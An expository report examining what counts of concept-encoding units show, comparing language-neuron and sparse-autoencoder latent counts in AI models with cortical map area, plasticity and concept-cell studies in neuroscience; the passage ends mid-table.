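# What the number of units encoding a concept shows about a neural network

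## What is counted and what the count is said to show

Researchers often count the neurons in a neural network that respond to a concept, and treat the count as a sign of what the network can do, how it is biased or which concepts drive its output. The language model LLaMA-2 70B learned mostly from English text and performs best in English. In *Language-Specific Neurons*, Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024) counted 836 neurons in the model that are specific to English and 6,082 that are specific to French.

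If such a count measured ability, the two numbers should be reversed. Tang and colleagues guess that a dominant language needs fewer neurons of its own. They may be right, but then a low count would indicate strength, and a high count elsewhere could be interpreted the same way. The habit of counting comes partly from neuroscience. The same paper introduces its search by analogy with Broca's and Wernicke's areas, two regions of the human brain that support language.

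### The basic terms

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A *neuron* is one position in such a list. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. LLaMA-2 70B has about 2.29 million neurons. A neuron's output for a particular input is its *activation*, which might be 2.0 at the word "dog" and 0 at the word "tax".

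The activations of a whole layer mark a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. A *direction* in that space is a fixed pattern of activation across the neurons. For example, language models represent words as lists of numbers, and the difference between the lists for "man" and "woman" is roughly the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so there is a direction for gender. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network itself represents, often as a direction; "is written in French" may be one. The term is hard to define. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three definitions and tentatively choose a property for which a large enough network would reliably have a dedicated neuron. A *concept* is whatever the researcher has in mind, and the network may have no feature that matches it.

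Some neurons respond to one recognizable thing. Others, called *polysemantic*, respond to several unrelated things. In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) discusses one such neuron in an image classifier. The images that activate it most strongly show cat heads, car fronts or bee bodies, depending on the run.

One explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a layer stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. When Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions, with each feature absent from 90% of inputs, the five directions formed a pentagon. The overlap causes little interference because two features are seldom present at once. But polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues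 (2026) take two features that lie along two neurons, one along each, and rotate both by 45 degrees. Each neuron then responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles and no information is lost.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Each learned direction, with its activation, is a *latent*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained a sparse autoencoder with about 34 million latents on Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, and found a latent that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in pictures. They call their latents "features", as many papers do, but a latent is only an estimate of a feature, so a count of latents may differ from a count of features.

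### Four counts of one network

Suppose that a layer has three neurons and that a researcher cares about two concepts, dogs and taxes. These are invented average activations:

| Neuron | Sentences about dogs | Sentences about taxes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

The number of neurons that encode a concept depends on the criterion for encoding. If any activation above zero counts, three neurons encode dogs and one encodes taxes. If a neuron must be *selective*, say by responding at least twice as strongly to one concept as to the other, two encode dogs and one encodes taxes. The second count of dog neurons excludes neuron C, even though it responds to dogs. The count of 836 English neurons also requires selectivity. Tang and colleagues don't count a neuron as English if it is equally active in English and the six other languages they examined, however much it contributes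 to the model's English.

It is also possible to ask how much of the layer's space a feature takes up. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensions given to feature *i* as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert v_i \rVert^2}{\sum_k (u_i \cdot v_k)^2}$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of the feature, $u_i$ is the same direction scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features *k*, including *i* itself. A feature whose direction does not overlap with any other gets a full dimension. In the example, the direction for dogs is (2, 2, 1) and the direction for taxes is (0, 0, 3). Both have a squared length of 9, and their overlap adds 1 to the denominator, so each concept gets 9/10 of a dimension, even though three times as many neurons respond to dogs as to taxes.

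These shares can never add up to more than the number of dimensions. Neuron counts have no such limit, because one neuron can be counted for several concepts. For example, the seven language counts for LLaMA-2 70B add up to about 34,500 but include only about 23,000 distinct neurons. Shi and colleagues list the share of dimensions as one of seven different quantities called capacity.

The number of latents does not follow from the table at all. The entries are averages, and sentences about income tax, inheritance tax and tax fraud will differ a little in their activations. A sparse autoencoder with room for two latents might learn one for each concept. With room for six, it might learn one for dogs, four for kinds of tax and one for something else. The four counts then look like this:

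| Count | Dogs | Taxes |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with any response | 3 | 1 |
| Neurons with a selective response | 2 | 1 |
| Dimensions | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Latents, in a dictionary of six | 1 | 4 |

Dogs come out ahead, level or behind, and the network is the same throughout.

In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) trained a small language model on 37 novels by ten women of the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and then trained a sparse autoencoder on each of its eight layers. They ran 665 short prompts through the model, each labeled for eleven concepts, and assigned every sufficiently selective latent to the concept whose prompts it picked out best. "Female" received 121 latents, "marriage" 80, "male" 74 and "wealth" 22. These totals cover all eight layers, so a concept that persists from layer to layer can be counted several times. The six latents that picked out their concept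 most accurately all belonged to "male", although "female" and "marriage" had more latents. Mahran and Simbeck conclude from the counts and accuracies together that the model encodes gender and broad social structure most strongly. They suggest using the same procedure to find bias in hiring and health care.

### Three claims about the model

A count of 121 latents is far from enough to establish a finding about bias, and someone could just as well use the same number to support a claim about something else.

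A claim about *capability* is that the model performs better at tasks involving a concept when more units encode it. To test this, researchers would measure performance on many concepts and compare the scores with the counts. For languages, the score could be how well the model predicts unseen text in each. Tang and colleagues instead switched off the French neurons and saw the model's French get worse. Their experiment tests whether the model uses those neurons, but not whether having six thousand of them would make its French better than having one thousand.

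*Bias* is a systematic skew in how the model treats a group or topic, or in what it associates with that group or topic. An imbalance of 121 to 74 doesn't clearly indicate a bias in either direction. The model might stereotype women more or describe them in finer detail, or the novels might contain more varied material about them. Comparing the model's outputs on paired inputs that differ only in the group, such as the same job application under a woman's name and a man's, would settle the matter.

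*Salience* is how strongly a concept, when present, influences the model's processing and output. Testing it requires switching off the units on inputs that contain the concept (an *ablation*) and comparing the change in output with the change from switching off the same number of random units. According to Freiesleben, part of a network represents a concept only if it becomes active when the concept is present and removing that part eliminates or changes the concept's effect on the prediction. Most counting procedures test only the first condition.

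Any one of these claims can be true of a model without the others being true. In discussing the deception latents they found in Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing about lies from being able to lie and from actually lying. Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on six levels. Finding a set of units that respond to a concept supports a claim at the lowest level, that the activations carry some information about the concept. A claim about salience belongs at the fifth level, which requires an intervention.

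### When a count is evidence

This report treats a count as evidence for a claim only if the count would probably have been different had the claim been false. This standard applies the severity requirement that the philosopher of science Deborah Mayo has long defended. Mayo (2025), in *Severe Testing*, argues that a hypothesis must not only agree with the data but also have passed a test that it would probably have failed if it were false. A total of 6,082 French neurons agrees with the claim that LLaMA-2 is good at French, but we cannot tell from the total alone how many there would be if its French were poor.

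Suppose that 60% of models that handle French better than Vietnamese have more French neurons than Vietnamese ones, and that 50% of other models do too. Finding more French neurons in a model then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.60/0.50 = 1.2 in favor of the claim that it handles French better. Somebody who began at even odds should move to 6 to 5, or from 50% to about 55%. This is not a severe test of the claim, because the claim would pass half the time even if it were false.

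Under the philosopher Ian Hacking's law of likelihood, data favor one hypothesis over another whenever the ratio exceeds one, so a ratio of 1.2 still counts as support. Hacking came to doubt that a given ratio means the same strength of evidence in every application, as *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022) recounts. Mayo objects that the ratio may compare a hypothesis with only one rival. A single white swan refutes "all swans are black", and so favors "90% of swans are white" over it by an infinite ratio, but barely tests the 90% figure. Neuron counts can be misread in the same way. Thousands of French neurons are far more probable in a model that has learned French than in one that has never encountered the language, but hardly anyone needed to rule out the latter. So the 50% in the example has to cover every way the high count could arise while the claim is false.

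### What else produces a high count

One cause of differences in the count is how often a concept occurs in the training data. Templeton and colleagues found a systematic relationship between a concept's frequency and how large a dictionary must be before it contains a latent for that concept. Models are usually better at frequent concepts too, so the count might correlate with ability only because both depend on frequency. However, English has the fewest neurons in LLaMA-2, even though it is the most frequent language in the training data.

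A concept may also be difficult or varied. In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) studied how OpenCoder-1.5B, a code-writing model, responds to elements of Python. The word "for" can start a loop or appear in a comprehension, a compact way of building a list. The neurons that respond most strongly to the two uses overlap by only about a quarter, so counting both uses as one concept gives about 75% more neurons than counting loops alone.

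Several units can carry the same information, and this redundancy raises the count without adding any. Freiesleben notes that up to 37 units in ResNet, an image classifier, match the concept "airplane". The number alone does not show whether these units carry different information or the same information.

The count of 37 also depends on the *detection rule*, the procedure and threshold that decide whether a unit counts. For a unit to count here, the area where it was active and the area people had marked as airplane needed to share only 4% of their combined area. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) gives a starker example with neurons that respond to numbers. Some respond more strongly to larger numbers, while others have a bell-shaped response that peaks mid-range. Selecting neurons by their linear correlation with the number can find only those whose response steadily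 rises or falls, so the share of bell-shaped neurons is zero in every model. Selecting the 30 neurons that a quadratic curve fits best brings the share up to 43% in some models.

Sometimes the rule for selecting neurons sets the count. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) ranks neurons by how well each one separates sentences with a concept from the rest, and keeps the top of the ranking. Wilam keeps the top 5%, which gives every Python construct exactly 7,373 neurons. Both appropriately use the lists for purposes other than counting, since the researcher chooses how long each list is. The studies also define "activation" differently. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two numbers, one of which acts as a gate. Tang and colleagues check whether the gate is above zero, Wilam records the product, and *Psychological Concept Neurons* takes the value before the nonlinear function.

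The remaining possibility is chance. Anyone who tests 2.29 million neurons at the usual 5% significance level should expect more than 100,000 to pass even if none is related to the concept. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found regions that seemed to respond to the emotions shown. The paper reports a similar result for BERT, a language model, after its weights were replaced with random ones. On 300 sentences from film reviews, parts of the model's activations still correlate with whether the review is favorable.

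A correction for the number of tests removes those correlations, but not the ones that arise because even random weights pass on some information about the input. An untrained network of the same design is therefore a better comparison. Wilam made this comparison by drawing two sets of prompts for each Python construct and listing the most responsive neurons for each set. Two random lists would overlap by 5%. The overlap was 84% in the trained model at its earliest checkpoint and 28% in the untrained network, so a list of neurons can be partly repeatable before the network has learned anything.

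## Cortical area and ability in the brain

Inferring ability from the number of neurons works best in vision. The *primary visual cortex*, or V1, is a folded sheet of tissue at the back of the brain. It holds a map of the visual field, in which neighboring neurons respond to neighboring points in the scene. The map is heavily distorted. A coin in the center of gaze activates far more of the sheet than the same coin at the edge of vision, and people can read the date on it only in the center. Each square millimeter of V1 holds roughly the same number of neurons, so neuroscientists usually measure area instead of counting cells.

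### Magnification and acuity

In 1961 Daniel and Whitteridge mapped V1 in monkeys and described the distortion with a *cortical magnification factor*, the number of millimeters of cortex that serve one degree of the visual field. (A thumb at arm's length is about two degrees wide.) For humans, a standard formula comes from Horton and Hoyt, who compared the location of patients' brain injuries with the parts of the visual field the patients had lost. *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance* uses a squared version of it to predict areas. The linear version is

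$$M(E) = \frac{17.3}{E + 0.75}$$

where $M$ is in millimeters per degree and $E$ is the *eccentricity*, the distance from the center of gaze in degrees. At 1 degree the formula gives 17.3/1.75, or 9.9 mm. At 10 degrees it gives 17.3/10.75, or 1.6 mm. The cortex is a surface, so the difference in neurons is the square of this: one square degree of the scene gets about 98 mm² of cortex at the first position and 2.6 mm² at the second, or 38 times less. Between the center of gaze and the far periphery, magnification falls about a hundredfold, according to *Unpacking the V1 map*.

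Acuity also falls with distance from the center of vision. The reciprocal of $M$, in degrees per millimeter, increases linearly with $E$, and the size of the smallest detail people can make out increases roughly linearly too. Duncan and Boynton (2003) used brain scans and eye tests to measure V1 magnification and acuity in the same people, and found that the two were correlated.

How well cortical magnification predicts visual ability depends on the task. In a vernier task, people judge whether two lines placed end to end are slightly out of line. Levi, Klein and Aitsebaomo (1985) found that performance on this task declines about as fast as magnification does, roughly sixfold between 1 and 10 degrees. The width of the finest stripes people can see changes more slowly, increasing by something like three or four times over the same range.

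The retina also confounds this correlation, because it has more cells at its center. Almost any measure of the visual system will therefore decline with eccentricity, and any two such measures will correlate. Comparing points at the same distance from the center but in different directions is more informative. People see better to the left and right of where they are looking than above and below it, and better below than above. The Horton and Hoyt formula ignores direction, and *Cortical magnification in human visual cortex parallels task performance* reports that the measured areas were larger than the formula predicts along the horizontal and smaller along the vertical. More cortex is therefore devoted to the horizontal, where people also see better. V1 is also more than twice as large in some people as in others, and *Linking individual differences in human primary visual cortex to contrast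 sensitivity* reports that people with a larger V1 tend to be better at detecting faint patterns. Either comparison could have shown no link between cortical area and ability, so both are better evidence of one than the decline with eccentricity.

The body has a similar map in the *primary somatosensory cortex*, or S1, which responds to touch. Fingertips and lips take up more of it than the whole back, and people can feel two points as separate when the points are a few millimeters apart on a fingertip but several centimeters apart on the back. An extreme case is the star-nosed mole, a nearly blind animal that hunts with 22 fleshy rays around its nostrils. Catania and Kaas showed that the mole sweeps the whole star over the ground, then inspects anything promising with the lowest pair of rays. Each of these two rays is among the smallest on its side of the star but takes up about a quarter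 of that side's area in the cortex, more than its share of nerve fibers would predict. In the mole, a ray's cortical area is related to how the animal uses the ray as well as to how much input the ray supplies.

Jerison generalized from such cases in 1973 with his *principle of proper mass*, which holds that the amount of brain tissue devoted to a function matches the amount of information processing the function requires. A function can require a lot of processing and still be performed badly, so even if the principle holds, a large area shows that a task is demanding but doesn't show that the brain does it well.

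### Why more neurons should mean finer discrimination

A theory called *efficient coding* fills in that step. It treats the brain as having a limited supply of neurons and spikes, the electrical pulses with which neurons signal, and asks how best to spend them. Ganguli and Simoncelli (2014) worked out the answer for a stimulus that varies along one dimension, such as the frequency of a tone. Let $p(s)$ be how common the value $s$ is in the environment, $d(s)$ the density of neurons whose preferred value is near $s$, and $g(s)$ how strongly those neurons respond. The *discrimination threshold* $\delta(s)$ is the smallest change from $s$ that an observer can detect. At best, it follows

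$$\delta(s) \propto \frac{1}{d(s)\sqrt{g(s)}}$$

Doubling the density of neurons halves the threshold, because neurons in a dense part of the range are also more narrowly tuned, so their responses change more steeply as the stimulus changes.

To transmit as much information as possible, a population of neurons should have a density proportional to how common each stimulus is, $p(s)$, and the same strength of response everywhere. A tone 16 times as common as another then gets 16 times the neurons and has one-sixteenth the discrimination threshold. To minimize the average squared threshold instead, density should be proportional to the square root of $p(s)$, and neurons in the dense regions should respond less strongly. The more common tone then gets 4 times the neurons and has half the threshold. More neurons go with finer discrimination in both cases, but calculating one from the other requires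 knowing what the system is optimized for.

The derivation also assumes that noise is independent across neurons, because pooling neurons helps less when they share noise. It further assumes that each tuning curve has a single peak, that the curves tile the range smoothly, and that the numbers of neurons and spikes are fixed.

Even when all of this holds, the theory predicts that common and rare tones differ in only one kind of count, the number of neurons with preferences inside a given range, say between 5.0 and 5.1 kHz. Any single tone activates the same number of neurons whether it is common or rare, because tuning narrows in exact proportion to density. The counts of language neurons and "female" latents in the previous section have no comparable range of preferences.

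### Maps that grow with practice

Efficient coding describes a system that has already adapted to its environment. It doesn't imply that gaining neurons for a task makes a brain better at it, or that a brain must gain neurons to improve. Experiments on hearing have tested both ideas.

Neurons in the *primary auditory cortex*, or A1, are arranged in order of the frequency they respond to most strongly. In 1993 Recanzone and colleagues trained monkeys to distinguish tones of slightly different frequency and then mapped A1. *Auditory Perceptual Learning and Changes in the Conceptualization of Auditory Cortex* (Irvine, 2018) reviews this study and later ones. The area for the trained frequencies was seven to nine times as large as in monkeys without that training. Most of the animals practiced detecting increases in frequency, but one also had occasional trials with decreases. It got better at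 detecting increases and worse at detecting decreases, and the researchers found no area for the lower frequencies, as one would expect if area produces ability and cortical area is limited.

Polley and colleagues (2006) ruled out the possibility that the map grows simply because an animal hears certain sounds for weeks during practice. They played almost the same sounds to two groups of rats. One group had to pick out a tone by its frequency, 5 kHz, and the other by its loudness, 35 decibels. The area for frequencies around 5 kHz roughly doubled in the first group, and the area for loudness near 35 decibels grew in the second. Each group's map of the other feature stayed as it was. In both groups, the rats whose maps changed more had also learned more.

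Since the maps followed what the rats were paying attention to, area might track how much a sound matters to an animal instead of how well the animal hears it. Rutkowski and Weinberger (2005) proposed this in *Encoding of Learned Importance of Sound by Magnitude of Representational Area*. They trained rats to press a bar for water when a tone sounded, and varied the tone's importance by depriving the rats of different amounts of water. Thirstier rats performed better, and rats that performed better had larger areas for the tone's frequency. A follow-up, *Extinction reveals that primary sensory cortex predicts reinforcement outcome*, trained 11 rats to press a bar at a 5 kHz tone, stopped the rewards and then mapped A1 to test whether the extra area stood for the expectation of water, in which case it should disappear. As its title indicates, the study ties A1 to the expected reward.

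These results concern salience, because a rat that presses a bar when it hears a tone only has to notice the tone, not distinguish it from similar ones. Irvine excludes such tasks from perceptual learning for this reason. If area can grow either because a sound has become important or because the animal has become better at telling sounds apart, a researcher can't tell from a large area alone which has happened.

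### Skill without a larger map

Brown and colleagues (2004) repeated the frequency training with cats. The cats improved, but their maps did not differ from those of untrained cats, whether the researchers defined the relevant area by the frequency to which each neuron is most sensitive, the frequency to which it responds most strongly, or its response to the training tones. While practicing frequency increases, the cats also got better at detecting decreases, whereas Recanzone's monkey had got worse. Witte and Kipke (2005) recorded from cats during training and found that the number of neurons tuned to the trained frequencies fell.

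Talwar and Gerstein (2001) enlarged the area for a band of frequencies in rats by stimulating the cortex with electrodes, but the rats became no better at distinguishing those frequencies. *Cortical encoding of pitch*, a review, concludes from this that a larger area is not sufficient for perceptual learning. Irvine is more cautious, because electrical stimulation may enlarge a map through changes in circuitry that differ from those of ordinary learning. He supports this objection with a study by Han and colleagues (2007), who raised rats in an environment with a single tone. The area for that tone grew, and the rats became worse at distinguishing frequencies near it.

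The objection preserves the idea that the right sort of expansion improves hearing, but it also means that the size of an area on a cortical map isn't enough to infer ability. An area enlarged by training and one enlarged by early exposure to monotonous sound look alike when researchers measure only their size, even though one may go with sharper hearing and the other with duller hearing.

Extra neurons that prefer a single frequency might not help to distinguish it from nearby frequencies. A neuron that prefers 5 kHz responds at nearly its maximum to 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 kHz, so its response hardly differs between them. A neuron that prefers 6 kHz may be on the steep side of its tuning curve at 5 kHz, where a small change in frequency makes a large difference to its response. Schoups and colleagues (2001) found this pattern in monkeys that learned to judge the tilt of lines. Training changed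 the tuning of V1 neurons that preferred nearby tilts, but did not raise the proportion that preferred the trained tilt. A count of neurons by preferred stimulus would not have shown this change. However, according to Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, the change explained less than 10% of the improvement in the monkeys' performance.

Reed and colleagues (2011), in Michael Kilgard's laboratory, played low tones to rats while stimulating the nucleus basalis, a region deep in the brain that is involved in motivated learning. This enlarged the low-frequency part of the cortical map before the rats had practiced anything. According to Scientific American's *The Learning Brain Gets Bigger--Then Smaller*, the rats with enlarged maps then learned to distinguish low tones within three days, while control rats took more than a week. Within 35 days the enlarged areas had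 shrunk to their original size, but the rats could still distinguish the tones as well as before. Rats that learned by practice alone went through the same sequence of growth, improvement and shrinkage.

The larger cortical map helped the rats learn the skill, but they did not need the larger map to perform it afterward. By the end, skilled and untrained rats had maps of about the same size, so no one could have told them apart by map area.

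According to Kilgard, cortical area expands during learning because it can't be predicted which changes will solve a new problem. The brain therefore recruits many neurons, and practice selects a small circuit from among them. Once the circuit works, the other neurons can return to their earlier roles. This also explains how an animal can learn many skills without running out of cortex, which would be hard if all the neurons recruited for each skill stayed committed to it.

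Evidence from movement fits this account. Makin and Krakauer cite two studies of motor learning in which maps grew and then contracted while the skill remained. They also compare experiments on squirrel monkeys that had small strokes in the hand area of the motor cortex. In monkeys that trained intensively, the finger area grew and dexterity returned in three to four weeks. Untrained monkeys regained their former dexterity in about two months, even though the finger area next to the injury shrank. In vision, Yotsumoto and colleagues (2008) scanned people as they practiced a texture task. Activity in V1 rose and then fell back while performance stayed high, although the active region never grew.

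The account could also reconcile the studies of hearing if the researchers who found no expansion had looked too late, but Irvine doubts that they did. Witte and Kipke recorded throughout training and would have seen a temporary increase. Brown's cats improved at untrained frequencies during training, which is hard to explain if those frequencies lost cortical area, even temporarily. According to *Does Size Really Matter?*, mice learn the significance of their pups' ultrasonic calls without any expansion. Instead, neurons tuned to low frequencies receive more inhibition. Expansion is probably one of several ways the brain acquires a skill.

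It is still unknown what remains after a map has shrunk, but some of the candidates would not show up in a count of neurons. One is a reduction in noise. Von Trapp and colleagues (2016) trained gerbils to detect fluctuations in loudness and found that the responses of their auditory neurons became less variable while the animals performed the task, with no change in tuning. Another is a change in how later stages use the signal. Law and Gold (2008) trained monkeys to judge the direction of moving dots. The motion-sensitive neurons in visual cortex did not change, and the improvement appeared in a later area that uses their output to reach a decision.

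Learning can also change the number of sites counted as responsive without changing what neurons prefer. Blake and Spingath (2015), in *The most sensitive inputs to cutaneous representing regions of primary somatosensory cortex*, recorded from electrodes in S1 of two monkeys, for 84 days in one and 202 in the other, while the monkeys learned to detect taps on their fingers. Responses at many sites became stronger after learning, and not only to the finger relevant to the task. But at most of the sites they could follow, part of the most sensitive patch of skin stayed the same throughout. If every response becomes stronger, more sites will exceed any fixed threshold, and the map will appear to expand.

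### Maps after amputation

For decades, the most famous evidence that an area of cortex can come to represent a different body part came from amputation. When a monkey loses its middle finger, the part of S1 that used to respond to that finger begins to respond to the fingers on either side. After the loss of sensation from a whole arm, the hand area responds to touch on the face. Researchers usually took this to mean that the body parts represented next to the deprived cortex had gained its neurons, and that they should benefit from having more.

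Makin and Krakauer argue that the neighboring fingers do not benefit. People who have lost a finger do not feel fainter touches or make out finer detail with the fingers next to it. The apparent takeover may also come from the way researchers draw maps. In a *winner-takes-all* map, each location belongs to whichever body part activates it most. Suppose a spot responds at strength 5 to the index finger, 3 to the middle finger and 2 to the thumb. The map assigns it to the index finger. If the index finger is gone, researchers can't test it, so the map assigns the spot to the middle finger, even though its response to the middle finger is still 3.

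A brain-imaging study that Makin and Krakauer describe demonstrates this in people. Researchers numbed the index finger with a nerve block and mapped the other four, whose areas appeared to spread into the index finger's area. They then reanalyzed the scans from before the block, leaving out the index finger, and got a statistically identical map. The apparent spread was therefore no evidence that the brain had changed, since it would have appeared either way.

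Another weakness of the amputee studies was that they compared amputees with other people. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) instead scanned three adults before a planned amputation and again afterward, for up to five years in one case. The participants moved their fingers before the operation and their phantom fingers after it. All three felt the missing hand vividly, and attempts to move it contracted muscles in the remaining part of the arm. For each finger, the pattern of activity before amputation correlated with the pattern six months after it, with coefficients between 0.68 and 0.91. A classifier trained on scans from before the operation identified phantom finger movements in the last scans with about 90%, 67% and 89% accuracy in the three participants. Activity for the lips did not move into the hand area.

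Three people is a small sample, and two of them showed some loss of distinctness between fingers by the final scan. However, the changes over six months were generally within the range of 16 able-bodied controls, and the results resembled those of 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier. Some researchers still hold the older view. *Ipsilateral inhibitory rTMS restores interhemispheric motor cortex balance*, a 2026 study of two amputees with phantom pain, reports that motor maps for the remaining part of the limb were enlarged and became more normal as the pain subsided.

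Stable cortical maps make it as hard to infer ability from the size of an area as unstable ones do. The participants in Schone's study kept an intact hand area for months or years after losing the hand and the ability to pick anything up with it. A rat can also have a skill without an enlarged cortical area.

### What makes area informative

Area nevertheless predicts acuity in V1, for reasons related to how sensory maps are built. The neurons are arranged in order, so a researcher can find the cells that serve a particular square degree in one place and divide their area by degrees, a quantity that exists independently of the brain. Acuity is also measured in degrees, so the two can be compared directly. The cortex may also repeat the same circuit across the map. *Unpacking the V1 map* calls the corresponding prediction "cortical constancy": if V1 consists of many copies of one circuit,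 then each stripe in a pattern of the preferred fineness should cover the same number of millimeters of cortex at every eccentricity. To the extent that this is true, more area means more copies of the circuit for each degree. The paper's subtitle reports that the relation differs from one dimension of the map to another, so it is true only in part.

The input is also fixed in adults, since nerves from the retina and the skin keep reaching the same places, and anatomists can count the fibers separately. The map changes when the input changes. In *Cutting a nerve of the hand alters the organization of digit maps*, Weber, Marshall and colleagues (2026) scanned 21 people whose hand nerves surgeons had repaired, along with 30 controls. A severed nerve regrows without guidance, so its fibers may end up in a different part of the hand. The patients' finger maps in S1 were distorted, probably because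 of the misdirected fibers, while the cortical circuits themselves may have changed little. The researchers found no credible link between how distorted a patient's map was and how impaired the hand was.

Few of these conditions hold outside the sensory maps. The neurons in an artificial network's hidden layers usually have no order, so shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the output. Their inputs change throughout training, and French has no unit like the degree of visual angle by which to divide 6,082 neurons. Parts of the brain also lack such a layout. In the human medial temporal lobe, where some cells respond to a particular person or place, a cell that responds to a famous actress may be next to one that responds to a building.

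## Grandmother cells and how the search affects the count

The *medial temporal lobe* lies deep in each half of the brain and includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. People need it to form lasting memories of facts and events. Neuroscientists have argued since the 1960s about how many of its neurons represent any one person or place. Researchers can't check them all, so they record from a few dozen at a time and estimate the total. The estimate depends on which pictures they show and on what they assume about the neurons they missed.

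### One neuron, a few, or half of them

Around 1969 Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT about a fictitious surgeon who erased a patient's concept of his mother by removing the several thousand neurons that represented her. The surgeon then moved on to grandmothers. Neuroscientists have since called a neuron that represents only one person or thing a *grandmother cell*. Lettvin's surgeon had to remove thousands of cells to erase one concept, although the name suggests a single cell for each.

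The main alternative is a *distributed* code, in which a concept is a pattern of activity across many neurons and each neuron takes part in many patterns. Twenty neurons that are each either on or off can represent 20 concepts if each neuron represents one, but 2²⁰, or just over a million, if each pattern does. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed an intermediate scheme, in which only a small proportion of high-level neurons are active at any time and each of those carries a lot of information. This is a *sparse* code. If exactly five of the 20 neurons are active for each concept, there are 15,504 possible patterns.

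Counting neurons would be nearly pointless in a fully distributed code. About half the neurons are active for any concept, so the count would be around ten for a grandmother and for everyone else. Counts can differ greatly between concepts only if the code is fairly sparse.

### Neurons that respond to Jennifer Aniston

The best-known evidence comes from eight patients with epilepsy, whose doctors had implanted electrodes to find the source of their seizures. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) began each experiment with a screening session, in which they showed the patient about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, some of them chosen after an interview with the patient. If a picture made a neuron respond, they showed the patient three to eight different views of the same subject a few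 hours later. They counted a response only if it included at least two spikes and exceeded the neuron's usual activity by five standard deviations.

Of the 993 units recorded in the later sessions, 132 responded to at least one picture, and 51 of those responded to different views of the same person, landmark, animal or object. One unit in the hippocampus responded to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston by herself, but not to the other 80 pictures, including those of her with Brad Pitt. Another unit responded to pictures of Halle Berry, even when she was drawn or dressed as Catwoman, and to her written name. Neuroscientists now call such neurons *concept cells*.

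Even the number of units recorded depends on how the signals are sorted. An electrode often picks up several neurons at once, and software separates them by the shape of their spikes. Only 343 of the 993 units were clearly single neurons. The wire that recorded the Aniston neuron also recorded one that responded to the basketball player Kobe Bryant. Quian Quiroga writes in *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL* that with poor sorting, the two would have looked like one unit that responded to both people. That unit would have seemed polysemantic only because of the sorting error.

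The researchers also had to decide what counted as one concept. A unit in another patient responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient believed both buildings were the Sydney Opera House, so Quian Quiroga and colleagues treated them as one landmark. If they had labeled the pictures without asking the patient, they would have recorded a response to two concepts.

Quian Quiroga and colleagues did not think they had found grandmother cells. Some units responded to more than one person or object, and half an hour of recording leaves almost everything the patient knows untested. When they recorded the Aniston neuron again the next day, it also responded to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the series *Friends*. *Long-term coding of personal and universal associations underlying the memory web* (De Falco, Ison and colleagues, 2016) found that when a neuron responds to several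 concepts, those concepts are typically related.

A further argument, which Quian Quiroga and three of his co-authors also made in a 2008 article called *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe*, is that they found such neurons too easily. The medial temporal lobes contain about a billion neurons. If only one of them represented Aniston, a team that recorded 100 neurons would have a one in ten million chance of including it. If 0.2% of neurons respond to her, each recorded neuron has a 99.8% chance of not being one of them, and the chance that at least one of the 100 responds is

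$$1 - 0.998^{100} \approx 18\%$$

With 100 such concepts in the screening session, the team should find a neuron for about 18 and none for the other 82, although all 100 have equally many neurons. A concept with twice as many neurons would produce a response in 33% of such recordings. So finding a neuron for one actress and none for another is weak evidence about which actress has more neurons. The later sessions use only the pictures that produced a response. This is still normal practice. *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses*, a 2025 study of nine patients, tested responses to two people in each session, chosen from those who had already made a recorded neuron respond. This is a sensible way to study how concept cells behave, but the number of people for whom a team finds cells mostly reflects how many neurons it recorded.

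### From recorded cells to neurons per concept

*Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe* (Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues, 2006) estimated how many neurons respond to a typical picture. The estimate assumes that every neuron responds to the same fraction *a* of all pictures, independently of the other neurons. On average, a fraction *a* of the neurons then responds to each picture.

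They began with no preference for any value of *a* between 0 and 1, and updated on the recordings with Bayes' theorem. For a neuron that responds to *s* out of *S* pictures, the probability of each value of *a* becomes proportional to

$$a^{s}(1-a)^{S-s}$$

The mean of this distribution is $(s+1)/(S+2)$. A neuron that responds to none of 100 pictures ($s=0$, $S=100$) therefore gives an estimate of 1/102, or about 1%, even if it would respond to one picture in a million. To allow lower estimates, Waydo and colleagues analyzed all the neurons in a session together. An average session had 42 units and 88 pictures, or about 3,700 unit-picture pairs. They calculated a distribution for each of 34 sessions in 11 patients and averaged the results.

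The mean was 0.54%, so about 5 million out of a billion neurons would respond to a typical picture. An adult can recognize perhaps 10,000 to 30,000 kinds of object, so each neuron would respond to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

Other reasonable choices give different answers from the same 1,425 units:

| Choice | Share of neurons | Neurons per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold of five standard deviations, mean | 0.54% | 5.4 million |
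| The same, but the most probable value | 0.23% | 2.3 million |
| Threshold of three standard deviations, mean | 1.2% | 12 million |
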